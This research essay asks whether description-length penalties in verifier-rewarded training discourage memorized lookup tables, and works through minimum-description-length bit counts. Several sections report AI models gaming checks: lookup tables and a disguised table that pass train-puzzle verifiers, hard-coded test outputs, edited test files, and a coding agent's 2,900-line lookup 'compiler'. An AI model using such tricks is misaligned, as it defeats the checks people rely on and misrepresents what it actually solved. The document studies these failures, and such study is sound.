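# Can compression penalties stop reward optimizers from memorizing instead of generalizing?

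## Lookup tables, general rules and what a reward can see

A compression penalty is a deduction from a training reward that grows with the length of a system's solution. Machine-learning researchers have long preferred short hypotheses to long ones, because a short hypothesis that fits many observations probably captures a pattern in them. The penalty applies that preference to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries responses and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The penalty responds to the worry that a system can often earn full reward by listing the right answer to every training case, without finding the rule that connects the cases.

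The policy is the system being trained. For a language model, it is a network that takes a prompt and produces a response. Its weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers that determine how likely each response is. The reward is a number assigned to each response, which language-model developers used to get mostly from a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open language model, introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the second network with a checking program called the verifier. For a maths problem, the verifier might compare the response's answer with the known one. The reward is a fixed amount if the response passes and zero if it fails.

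*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) defines R(x, y) as 1 if the verifier accepts response y to prompt x, and c(x, y) as 1 if the response does the intended task. Both are 0 otherwise. Training maximizes the average of R over prompts and the policy's responses. Because c does not appear in this objective, an accepted error, meaning a response with R = 1 and c = 0, earns the same reward as a correct response.

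### Two answers to a puzzle about trains

This is easy to see in a puzzle that Ryszard Michalski, a pioneer of machine learning, devised in the 1970s. Some trains travel east and others west, and the solver must work out from the properties of their cars what separates the two groups. The puzzle became a stock example in inductive logic programming (ILP), the branch of machine learning that learns logical rules from labelled examples and background facts. Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *SLR*, built a generator that produces such puzzles by the thousand for language models. The generator picks a hidden rule, then draws trains at random and labels each one by the rule until it has enough eastbound and westbound trains. It then writes a prompt that describes the trains, and a program that checks the answer.

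Here is a small task of that sort.

| Train | Cars | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| train0 | one red, one blue | eastbound |
| train1 | one blue | westbound |
| train2 | one green, one white | westbound |
| train3 | one red | eastbound |

The policy has to answer in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical statements. The intended answer is a rule:

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
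```

In English, a train T is eastbound if it has a car C and the colour of C is red. But the policy could also answer with a list:

```
eastbound(train0).
eastbound(train3).
```

To check either answer, the verifier loads it with the facts about the trains and queries whether "eastbound" follows for each train. It must follow for every eastbound train and for no westbound one. Prolog treats whatever it cannot derive as false, so the list does not need lines for train1 and train2. Both answers give yes, no, no, yes, so both get full reward. This is an extensional check, meaning that it tests only whether the given cases receive the right labels.

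The two answers differ on train4, a new train with a red car. The rule makes it eastbound. The list has no entry for it, so by default Prolog treats it, and every other new train, as westbound. On a new batch split evenly between the two directions, the list would be right half the time, no better than chance. The list is a lookup table, which stores the answer for each given case separately and is useless for new ones. A rule computes the answer from a case's properties, so it also applies to new cases.

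*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), the source of the red-car rule, reports that several RLVR-trained models submitted lists like the one above.

The prompt in *SLR* tells the model to aim for the shortest correct rule, meaning the one with the fewest conditions after the ":-" sign. But the judging program checks only whether the answer is valid Prolog, whether it labels every train correctly, and what fraction of the trains it labels correctly. None of these depends on length, so a longer rule that labels the trains equally well gets the same reward.

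Another reply is to fix the verifier. The 2026 paper by Helff and colleagues does this with an isomorphic check, which gives every train and car a new name, leaves colours and other attributes alone, and tests the same answer again. The red-car rule still passes because it contains no names, while the list fails because it refers to a train0 that no longer exists. Where this check is available, it is a more direct remedy than any penalty. But it would miss a lookup table that identified each eastbound train by a full description of its cars instead of its name. A compression penalty would still count against that table, because the table would need another entry for each eastbound train and the penalty grows with length.

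### Memorizing in the output and memorizing in the weights

The list of trains is memorization in the output, where anyone who reads the response can see the labels. But a policy can also memorize in its weights, and then the response may show no sign of it.

Suppose training repeats the same thousand puzzles. The policy may memorize the text of the red-car rule for puzzle 412 and produce it whenever that prompt appears, without working anything out. The response is one short line, and the rule holds even for new trains from puzzle 412. Testing on new trains, which exposes a lookup table written in the output, can therefore miss this one every time. The table is stored in the network's weights and maps puzzles to answers, so only a new puzzle will expose it.

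Memorization in the weights is hard to measure because a model can reach a correct answer in more than one way. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a model that has seen the value of 2 to the power of 100 in training. If it later gives the right value, it may have stored the digits or done the calculation. They therefore measure how many bits shorter an encoding of the training data becomes with the model's help, then subtract the savings that a good general model of the same kind of data would also provide. The remainder is information about that particular dataset. To find the most a network can hold, they trained on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and got about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. The figure varies between setups. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) got about 0.8 in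 a similar experiment on small networks.

Either figure leaves plenty of room to memorize the answers. The *SLR* benchmark has about 19,000 puzzles. If each rule takes 200 bits to write down (a guess, but only the order of magnitude matters), all the answers take 3.8 million bits. That is the capacity of roughly one million parameters at the higher figure and five million at the lower one. The policy that Helff and colleagues trained in 2026 had seven billion parameters, so lack of space won't force such a network to learn rules.

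Real models also show signs of this kind of storage. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested whether Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, could complete published benchmark problems when given only the first part, and found strong evidence that benchmark problems were in its training data.

A penalty on response length affects lookup tables in the output, but it doesn't directly affect those stored in the weights, because the memorized answer to puzzle 412 is already as short as one derived from a general rule. To affect tables in the weights, the penalty would have to apply to the policy itself, which is harder to measure than response length.

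### Charging for length

The proposal fits on one line:

reward = fit − λ × description length

Fit is the reward the verifier already gives, for instance 1 if every label is right and 0 otherwise. Description length is the number of bits or symbols it takes to write the solution in some fixed language. The penalty weight λ is the reward lost per unit of length.

With four trains, the list above has two lines and the rule has one longer line, so they are similar in length. With four hundred trains, half of them eastbound, the list has two hundred lines and the rule is unchanged. The break-even point is the number of examples, somewhere in between, at which the list becomes longer than the rule. Past that point, the rule gets a higher reward than the list at any positive λ, because both fit equally well and the rule has a smaller length penalty. But if λ times the length of the rule is more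 than 1, the policy does best with an empty response, which gets a higher reward than the rule.

Compression penalties rest on the principle of minimum description length (MDL). *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains that regularities in data allow a description shorter than a full listing, and that an MDL learner picks the shortest description that agrees with its observations. The fuller version of the principle also allows mistakes and counts the bits needed to correct them. Preferring short descriptions makes some sense because few predictors have them. At most 2^k predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer, so it would be surprising if one of them matched a long run of labels by luck.

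People were applying this principle to trains decades ago, and they knew it could fail. Srinivasan (1994) forwarded an open letter by the AI researcher Donald Michie, who had published Michalski's original ten trains in the computer press. Readers sent him several theories, all of which fitted the trains. One was that a train with a short closed car goes east and any other goes west. Another depended on whether the total number of sides on the loads divided 60. In such a case, Michie wrote, "we generally take the simplest and hope for the best". He then produced ten more trains, and all four of the theories he had quoted failed on them, including the simplest.

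Moya and colleagues prove that no addition to training that uses only the verifier's feedback can guarantee an improvement regardless of which accepted responses are correct and which are errors. Their argument takes any division of the accepted responses into these two groups and swaps them. The verifier gives the same verdicts as before, so training runs in the same way. If an addition makes errors rarer without harming correct responses under the original division, it makes correct responses rarer under the swapped one. They apply this argument to three existing penalties, including the common one for straying too far from a reference policy. They do not discuss length, but the argument also applies to length penalties, since swapping the groups does not change any response's length.

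Moya and colleagues note that a penalty may still work on particular tasks, and that a justified assumption linking the content of a response to its correctness can rule out the swapped division. "Tables are longer than rules" is an assumption of that sort. Because the penalty adds only an assumption about what right answers look like, and no new information about which answers are right, whether to use it on a given task depends on whether that assumption is likely to hold there.

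### What would count as working

Two measurements would settle whether the penalty works. Lookup tables should become rarer in the policy's responses, and performance should improve on new trains and, for tables in the weights, on new puzzles. Counting tables isn't enough, because a policy that has stopped answering also produces none. Nobody seems to have published an RLVR run on rule-finding tasks that includes an explicit description-length term in the reward and counts the resulting tables. For now, the case has to rest on derivation and on results from related problems.

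A length penalty could fail in three ways. First, the general rule may not be shorter than the lookup table. The easiest level in *SLR* shows the policy one eastbound and one westbound train. In Helff and colleagues' sample puzzle, the hidden rule is that an eastbound train has a long car. Writing that rule takes a head and two conditions, while the table is only `eastbound(train0).` A length penalty on this puzzle therefore pushes the policy towards the table.

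Or the policy may exploit the way length is measured. Suppose a designer penalized length as the *SLR* prompt defines it, by the number of conditions after the ":-" sign. A bare fact about a named train has no conditions, so a table of two hundred such facts would have a measured length of zero and beat every rule. Counting all the symbols would fix this problem, but any computable measure is a proxy for the simplicity people have in mind. Michie conceded this in October 1994, after running a contest with prizes for the shortest train rules, and said he would score future rounds using a different language.

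That contest also shows the remaining way to fail, in which the shortest solution is fully general but isn't the intended one. Michie and his co-organisers labelled twenty trains with a secret rule, Theory X, and asked for the smallest Prolog program that reproduced the labels. According to the organisers' results for the *East-West Challenge*, Theory X makes a train eastbound if it has a short closed car, or a car carrying circles and a later car carrying triangles. By their count of program symbols, Theory X had a size of 19 and the winning entry had a size of 16. The winning entry named no individual trains and got all twenty right, so it would have passed an extensional check and an isomorphic check, and a length penalty would have favoured it. In *Low Size-Complexity Inductive Logic Programming*, Turney compared the leading entries with Theory X on a hundred new trains. The winner agreed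 with Theory X on 80 percent of them. Three contestants had submitted the same rule, which was the same size as Theory X but agreed with it on only 50 percent.

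## What language models do when a lookup table passes the check

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff and colleagues gave 14 language models 1,000 train puzzles from SLR-Bench, a benchmark they had built with their puzzle generator the year before. GPT-5 Nano, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, answered more than a third of the puzzles with a lookup table.

SLR-Bench has 20 levels of difficulty, and its 1,000 test puzzles are split into four tiers of 250. According to Helff and colleagues in *SLR*, a basic-tier puzzle has two to six trains and a hidden rule with one or two conditions, while a hard-tier puzzle has 24 to 32 trains and a rule with four or five. Half the trains in each puzzle go east, so a lookup table that lists the eastbound trains in a hard puzzle needs 12 to 16 entries.

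### Counting the tables

Each model got one attempt at each puzzle. A program ran the extensional check on the answer. It then renamed the trains and cars in the puzzle's facts, without showing the model the new names, and ran the isomorphic check on the same answer.

An answer that passes before the renaming and fails after it must depend on the name of some train or car. Helff and colleagues count every such answer as a shortcut, and they credit a model with a correct rule only if its answer still passes after the renaming. The method requires only the final answer, so it works on closed models whose weights and reasoning can't be inspected.

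| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total tables | Hard puzzles with a correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 2% |
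| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Eight models without RLVR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0–14% |

The "effort" setting controls how much reasoning text the model generates before it answers. For GPT-5 Mini at high effort, Helff and colleagues report 84 in their text, but their counts for the four tiers add up to 83.

GPT-5 Nano's row shows how badly an extensional check can mislead. In the hard tier, the model found a correct rule for 3 percent of the puzzles and wrote lookup tables for another 74 percent. A verifier that checked only labels would have passed it on about 77 percent, compared with about 50 percent for GPT-5, a much stronger model.

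Some of the tables were plain lists. On one puzzle GPT-5 Mini wrote ten facts, from `eastbound(train0).` to `eastbound(train9).` On the next puzzle in the set, GPT-5 wrote something that looks more like a rule:

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, car0_1) ; ... ; has_car(T, car10_1).
```

The semicolons mean "or". A train goes east if it has any of the listed cars, and the list just names cars that belong to eastbound trains. Helff and colleagues find this version especially worrying because it suggests that training favours hiding a shortcut as well as using one. But a model could produce the disguised table just by following the requested format, because the prompt asks for a rule of the form `eastbound(Train) :- Body`, which the disguised table has and the plain list lacks.

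The models wrote tables of ten or more entries even though they were prompted to give the shortest correct rule. This isn't evidence against compression penalties, because a request in the prompt is not a penalty. The reward in *SLR* doesn't depend on length, and outsiders don't know what rewards OpenAI used for its models.

### Which models do it, and when

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. Their eight models without RLVR wrote no tables, but neither did two of the three OLMo models, which were trained with it. OLMo-3.1 32B had the same set-up as OLMo-3 32B but longer RLVR training, and the number of tables rose from 0 to 13 in 1,000. That increase fits the claim, but it is small. The training of the OLMo models, which come from the Allen Institute for AI, is public, whereas the paper marks the training method for OpenAI's models as presumed.

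Newer results weaken the general form of the claim. By July 2026, the project's online *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* covered more than 50 models and effort settings ("reward hacking" means earning reward without doing the intended task). OpenAI's models, including its open-weight GPT-OSS series, wrote all but 32 of the 1,143 tables on the leaderboard. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote 140, while each Gemini, Qwen, GLM and Kimi model wrote between 0 and 3.

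Many of the other developers' models were probably trained with RLVR too, since it is common. If so, RLVR with a weak check makes tables possible, but something more specific to OpenAI's training at the time explains most of the tables counted. Perhaps some of its training tasks rewarded tables, but this is a guess. OpenAI's later models may also write fewer tables. GPT-5.4 Mini wrote none, with about the same accuracy as GPT-5 Mini at medium effort.

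Of the 500 lookup tables in the paper, 459 were answers to medium or hard puzzles. Helff and colleagues suggest that models use a table when the rule is too hard to find and they would otherwise get no reward. A length penalty smaller than the reward would not remove that preference.

They also argue that more reasoning leads to more tables, citing GPT-5 Mini, whose count rises steadily with effort. The leaderboard doesn't support this as a general trend. GPT-5 Nano's count rises from 70 at low effort to 368 at medium, then falls to 325 at high. GPT-OSS 120B's count rises from 4 to 57, then falls to 11.

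### Training the same model on each check

Comparing finished models can't establish that the check causes the lookup tables, since the models differ in many other ways. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, a seven-billion-parameter model, on SLR-Bench. Each copy trained for about 500 steps with the standard OLMo RLVR procedure, which took 64 GPUs about two days. The only difference was that one copy got its reward from the extensional check and the other from the isomorphic check. In both runs, they tracked the reward each check would have given, out of a maximum of 10.

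In the extensional run, the two rewards rose together until about step 250. The extensional reward then kept climbing while the isomorphic reward levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. If each answer earned either 10 points or nothing, roughly a third of the answers were lookup tables by the end. In the isomorphic run, the two rewards stayed together throughout.

This is much stronger evidence than the comparison of finished models, because only the verifier changed. But it comes from one run per check, on one kind of puzzle, with a small model. Helff and colleagues say that larger models might behave differently and that they don't know how far the result extends to other kinds of reasoning.

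The run is encouraging but indirect evidence for compression penalties. Lookup tables stayed absent when they received no reward. A length penalty is a weaker deterrent, because a table that passes the check still receives the full reward minus the penalty. The policy's response depends on the size of the penalty and on what else it could have written.

### Hard-coded tests in programming

More evidence comes from programming, where developers often reward a model when its code passes a set of tests. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) defines hard-coding as writing code that takes its answers from the test cases instead of computing them. Typically the code recognizes the inputs of the visible tests and returns the expected outputs using a lookup table, a dictionary or a chain of if-statements. A real algorithm that handles a few small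 inputs separately doesn't count as hard-coding.

Language models seem to hard-code test cases only rarely on ordinary problems. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing and running files, on 154 hard competition problems. Each problem came with a file of tests that the agent could read and edit. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, Anthropic's Claude Code hard-coded test cases 2.1 percent of the time, OpenAI's Codex 0.7 percent, and Google's Gemini CLI never. On the other nine, where the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, the rates were 22 to 44 percent, or two to four problems per agent.

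*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the written specification, for example by changing an expected output from 2 to 3, and tells models to follow the specification. A model can then pass only by cheating. When a single expected value was changed, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real software repositories, but on only 2.9 percent of the tasks from a set of short competition problems.

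On the repository tasks with one changed value, OpenAI's models mostly hard-coded special cases for the tests, while the Claude models mostly edited the tests themselves. In one case, GPT-4.1 wrote code that checked for the exact attribute name used in a test and returned the value the test expected.

Models cheated more on repository tasks whose original versions were easy, the opposite of the pattern in the train puzzles. Zhong and colleagues suggest that on a complex task, a model has to understand a lot of code even to cheat. The two patterns are compatible because difficulty affects the two kinds of task differently. Making a train puzzle harder makes the rule harder to find but barely affects the lookup table. An altered coding task has no honest solution at any level, so its difficulty can only affect how hard it is to cheat.

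The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. On a version of the competition problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under a loose prompt. When Zhong and colleagues told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed, the rate fell to 1 percent. OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33 percent of the time under this stricter prompt. An instruction can reduce cheating without any change to the reward, but the effect varies across models. In the train puzzles, the request for short rules evidently wasn't enough.

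More recent models seem to cheat less. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had a hacking rate of 37.5 percent on impossible coding problems, or 20 percent with a prompt against hacking, and that these rates were lower than those of all previous models. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

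Training on one kind of cheating can produce hard-coding elsewhere. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a number puzzle in which a model could either find the right arithmetic expression or tamper with the files that defined and checked the problem. They first trained models on examples from a stronger model, about 1.2 percent of which cheated, and then applied RLVR. They then tested the models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden, and used a language model to judge which of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheating. The share judged to be cheating rose from 4 percent before any of this training to 41 percent after it for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models that had tampered with files in the puzzle hard-coded the visible tests on HumanEval.

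Khalifa and colleagues then tried subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever a program detected tampering during training. With larger deductions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate on HumanEval fell from 38 to 15 percent, and the model kept getting better at the number puzzle. A penalty in the reward can evidently reduce hard-coding, even on tasks outside the training set. But this penalty applied directly to cheating, which was easy to detect because it always involved editing a file. A length penalty is less direct because it also applies to honest solutions.

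### Hidden and fresh test cases

A more obvious remedy is to test the answer on cases that the policy hasn't seen, because a table has no entries for them. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests cut successful cheating on their repository tasks to nearly zero. This is partly due to their design, since a model can hardly guess which wrong answer an altered test requires without seeing the test. Hiding the tests also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks, presumably because visible tests help with honest work too. Letting the models read the tests but not edit them restored those scores, but it didn't eliminate special cases, because a model that can read a test can still hard-code its answer.

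*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) assigned coding agents 30 large programs, such as a database or an operating-system kernel. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests combined features to measure what the visible tests had missed. For a C compiler, which translates programs written in the language C into machine instructions, Codex built a lookup table. It ran the test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs, and wrote 2,900 lines of code that recognized each test program and printed the stored result. This code passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

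Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the model kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it kept the lookup table.

The real compiler was 7,900 lines long, so a compression penalty based on lines of code would have increased the table's lead. Lines are a crude measure, but the problem is general. A compiler is a very long "rule", and the tasks in *SpecBench* have only about 59 visible tests on average, so a table can easily stay below the break-even point. The hidden tests ranked the two programs correctly, while ranking them by length would have put the table first.

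More visible tests would make a lookup table longer, but they can't reliably replace hidden ones. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. Most of the gaps across their tasks came from programs whose parts didn't work together, and deliberate lookup tables were rare.

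A hidden test is better at catching wrong answers than at identifying cheating. Khalifa and colleagues point out that an ordinary bug can also make code pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Gabor and colleagues found honest solutions that failed a single hidden case. They also found three incomplete solutions from Claude Code that passed every hidden test because the tests covered too little, but no hard-coded solution to a clearly specified problem passed them all. False alarms are a problem when counting cheaters, but they matter less in a reward, because a wrong program should earn less whether or not the model cheated.

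Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested coding models in an environment sealed against leaks. Nearly all of them still looked for the answer in places such as the project's history, mostly on the hardest problems.

Fresh cases avoid that problem because they don't exist until the policy has answered. They would be easy to make for the train puzzles, since the generator already has the hidden rule and could draw and label new trains after each answer. This would catch tables that describe each train instead of naming it, which renaming misses. It would also fail some answers that fit every train in the prompt but differ from the hidden rule on others, a real possibility when the prompt shows only two trains. Many tasks have no such generator, so someone has to obtain each new label by experiment or by hand. If the table is longer than the rule, a length penalty is attractive for those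 tasks because it needs only the text of the answer.

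## What a table costs in bits and when a rule becomes cheaper

A length penalty favours rules only where they are shorter than tables. Counting lines is a poor way to compare the two, because one line of Prolog can hold a single fact or a rule with five conditions. Bits are a fairer unit. A solution's length in bits is the length of the message needed to send it to someone else. Measuring both tables and rules in bits makes it possible to calculate the point at which a rule becomes shorter than a table.

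### Sending a column of labels

Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, imagine a sender and a receiver who have the same data set, except that the receiver's copy lacks the last column, which gives each case's class. The sender has to transmit that column exactly, in as few bits as possible, using a code they agreed on in advance. In the train puzzles, the receiver would know every train's cars but not its direction.

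The sender could transmit the labels one by one. The alternative is a two-part message, with a hypothesis that predicts the labels from the properties, followed by a list of the cases it gets wrong. The receiver applies the hypothesis, corrects the exceptions and has the column. The total length is

L(h) + L(D|h)

where L(h) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis h, and L(D|h) is the number needed to describe the data D, here the labels, to someone who already has h. MDL picks the hypothesis with the smallest total. Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle in 1978. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, calls this two-part version "crude", because it gives no guidance on how to encode hypotheses. A survey, *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020), points to his 2007 textbook as the major reference.

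A hypothesis can also give probabilities instead of definite labels. An ideal code uses −log2 p bits to encode an outcome with probability p, so a fair coin toss takes one bit. A label predicted with 99 percent confidence needs about 0.014 bits if the prediction is right and 6.6 bits if it is wrong.

Quinlan and Rivest work through a data set of 14 Saturday mornings, with the weather on each and a label for whether it suited some unnamed activity. Sending the labels directly takes 14 bits. A decision tree, a branching series of questions, can classify all 14 mornings correctly by asking about outlook, humidity and wind. In their code, the tree takes 18.2 bits, and stating that none of its five branches has any exceptions takes another 5.6. The total is 23.8 bits, 9.8 more than sending the labels directly. Quinlan and Rivest conclude that with so little data, it is best to ignore the weather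 and guess that any new morning is suitable.

With more data, the tree would come to take fewer bits than the bare labels. If there were 28 mornings in the same proportions and the tree still made no mistakes, the same code would use 27.7 bits for the tree and 28 for the labels.

They also consider a tree that splits only on the number of the morning, which makes it a lookup table with one branch for each morning. Their code would make it about 31 bits long, more than twice as long as the bare labels, because the sender has to spell out 14 branches as well as 14 labels. So a table can have quite different lengths depending on how someone writes it, and this matters a lot for the trains.

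### A 25-bit rule

If the receiver knows that half of the n trains go east, as in every SLR-Bench puzzle, the table only has to specify which half. There are C(n, n/2) ways to choose half of the trains, so the sender can number the choices and transmit the number of the right one. This takes log2 C(n, n/2) bits, a little under one bit per train. The length depends little on the coding method. In *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, which uses description length to choose how a learning agent should summarize its past, Hutter (2009) compares four ways of coding such a sequence and gets essentially the same length from each.

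Suppose each condition in the rule names one of eight attributes, which takes 3 bits, and one of four values, which takes 2 bits. A rule with five conditions then takes 25 bits, however many trains there are.

| Trains | Table (bits) | Rule (bits) | 25-bit rules expected to fit random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17.5 | 25 | up to 180 |
| 28 | 25.3 | 25 | up to 0.8 |
| 100 | 96.3 | 25 | practically none |

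The break-even point is 28 trains. With 20 trains the table is shorter by 7.5 bits, and with 100 the rule is shorter by 71 bits. Since each extra train adds about one bit to the table, the break-even point is always a few trains more than the number of bits in the rule.

The last column shows how likely a short rule is to fit by chance. If the directions of 20 trains were assigned at random, up to 180 of the 2^25 possible 25-bit rules would be expected to match them. The expected number drops below one around the break-even point, and with 100 trains a chance match is virtually impossible. Learning theory uses this kind of counting to derive bounds on error.

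Below the break-even point, MDL correctly selects the bare labels, because there is too little evidence to settle on any rule of that length. Quinlan and Rivest could respond by sending no tree and guessing the majority class. That wouldn't help an RLVR policy, because a majority guess earns no reward, while the table earns full reward.

The sender and the policy also handle exceptions differently. Suppose a 25-bit rule gets 97 of 100 trains right. The sender needs about 7 bits to say that there are three exceptions and 17 to identify them, bringing the total to 49. That is still much shorter than the table, and shorter than any flawless rule of more than 49 bits. With an all-or-nothing verifier, the policy can use the imperfect rule only by writing the three exceptions into its answer, so the penalty applies to the rule and the table of exceptions together.

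### Where the rule wins in SLR-Bench

*SLR*, by Helff and colleagues, specifies SLR-Bench in enough detail for a rough estimate. For each level, it lists the number of trains, the number of conditions in the hidden rule, and the number of predicates, which are the properties and relations that a rule can mention. One predicate only links a train to its cars. The others are attributes, and they range from four at level 1 to eleven at level 20. Some attributes have two values, such as short or long, and payloads have seven. The estimate below allows 2 bits for every value, plus the logarithm of the number of attributes.

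The table of labels has two lengths here, one under the efficient code above and one as a list of names like those language models write. The list takes log2 n bits for each eastbound train.

| Level | Trains | Table, efficient code (bits) | Table, list of names (bits) | Conditions | Rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (basic) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 (basic) | 6 | 4 | 8 | 1–2 | 4–8 |
| 6 (easy) | 6 | 4 | 8 | 1–2 | 4–8 |
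| 10 (easy) | 12 | 10 | 22 | 2–3 | 9–14 |
| 11 (medium) | 14 | 12 | 27 | 2–3 | 9–14 |
| 15 (medium) | 22 | 19 | 49 | 4–5 | 20–25 |
| 16 (hard) | 24 | 21 | 55 | 4–5 | 21–26 |
| 20 (hard) | 32 | 29 | 80 | 5 | 27 |

The rule is not clearly shorter than the efficient table in any tier. The benchmark increases the number of trains and the number of conditions together, so the two lengths grow at about the same rate. At level 20 the rule is 2 bits shorter, but the estimate understates its length. Trains at that level have five or six cars, and using one more bit per condition to specify whether it concerns a car already mentioned or a new one would add 5 bits, making the table shorter. From level 6 on, a language model writes 30 percent of the hidden rules, and it is prompted to use devices like counting and recursion, which take longer to describe.

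From about level 10, the rule is clearly shorter than the list of names. In the hard tier, the list is two to three times as long as the rule. Most of the lookup tables that Helff and colleagues counted were in the medium and hard tiers, so a penalty on the length of the written answer would favour the rule where models write tables.

The list is so long mainly because it records the order of its entries, which the verifier ignores. Sixteen trains can appear in 16! orders, and specifying one takes 44 of the 80 bits at level 20. Quinlan and Rivest warn about this sort of waste because an inefficient code for exceptions tends to produce decision trees that are too large, while an inefficient code for trees tends to produce ones that are too small. In their tests on six data sets, two of the trees were probably too small, with error rates of 17.9 and 20.5 percent against 13.6 and 14.9 for a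 rival method.

Overstating the table's length in bits lets in bad rules, even if the aim is to get rid of tables. At level 20, a 60-bit rule is shorter than the 80-bit list, and up to two billion rules of that length could fit 32 randomly labelled trains. A policy that used one of these rules instead of the list would satisfy the penalty and the isomorphic check, but would probably do no better than the list on new trains.

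### What the receiver already knows

All these bit counts assume that the receiver has the descriptions of the trains but not the labels. A description length always depends on what the receiver already has. *Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021) uses this by measuring how the message length changes when sender and receiver also share some extra function of the inputs. A function that makes the labels easier to predict shortens the message.

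A prompt in SLR-Bench contains the labels, in lines such as `eastbound(train0).` and `westbound(train1).`, because the policy needs them to look for a rule. If the receiver also has the prompt, the sender can transmit the whole table with the instruction "copy the eastbound lines", which takes the same few bits for 20 trains as for 20,000. There is then no break-even point, and the penalty on tables disappears.

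This mistake is easy to make with a language model. The obvious way to measure an answer in bits is to add up −log2 p over its tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), where p is the probability some model assigns to each token after the prompt. Suppose a table with 16 entries takes 128 tokens and the model, once it has begun copying, gives each correct token a probability of 99 percent. The table then adds up to less than 2 bits. The model can't copy the rule from anywhere, so unless it has already worked the rule out, each choice of attribute and value adds to the rule's total. A designer who subtracted this measure from the reward would be rewarding the policy for writing tables.

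In principle, the prompt also lets the rule be encoded in few bits. "The shortest rule that fits the labels in the prompt" is a complete description of a rule, and its length doesn't depend on the puzzle. A receiver with unlimited time could decode it by searching. By this ideal standard, the rule and the table both take almost no bits, so the measure can't separate them. A real language model doesn't carry out the search when it assigns a probability to the next token, so in practice the measure tends to favor the table.

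The designer can fix this by removing the labels from the text given to the scoring model and keeping the trains. If the labels are random, any code then needs at least 29 bits on average to specify which 16 of the 32 trains go east. The designer would also have to remove the policy's reasoning, because it may repeat the labels.

### Letting any program count as a description

The bit counts so far come from a made-up code, with a certain set of attributes and 2 bits for every value. Accepting any computer program as a description might avoid such choices. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that prints the data and stops. Grünwald's first example is a string of 10,000 bits that repeats 0001 over and over. A one-line loop prints it, so its complexity is tiny. For 10,000 coin tosses, the shortest program will almost certainly have to contain the whole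 string.

For labels, the relevant version is K(Y|X), the length of the shortest program that prints the labels Y when given the inputs X. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) treats this length as a lower bound for practical codes, since the two-part codes it studies can't be shorter by more than a constant.

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose one could. Then someone could write a slightly longer program that searched through all possible strings until it found one with a complexity above a million bits, and printed it. The searching program might be only a few thousand bits long, and it would itself be a description of the string, which contradicts the calculated complexity. The length of any program that prints the data is still an upper limit on the data's complexity, but no method can determine, for every data set, whether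 a shorter program exists.

The choice of language can also affect which solution is shorter. For any two general-purpose programming languages there is a constant c such that, for every data set, the lengths of the shortest programs in the two languages differ by at most c, because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for the other. This is the invariance theorem, and it makes the choice of language unimportant for long enough data. But c is roughly the size of an interpreter, which could easily be thousands of bits. At level 20 of SLR-Bench the table and the rule differ by 2 bits. With 100 trains and a 25-bit rule the difference is 71 bits, and with 1,000 trains it is 970. On tasks of this size, the table can be shorter in one reasonable language and the rule shorter in another, and the theorem doesn't determine which is right. Grünwald lists this dependence on syntax,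 along with uncomputability, as a reason the ideal version of MDL isn't usable in practice.

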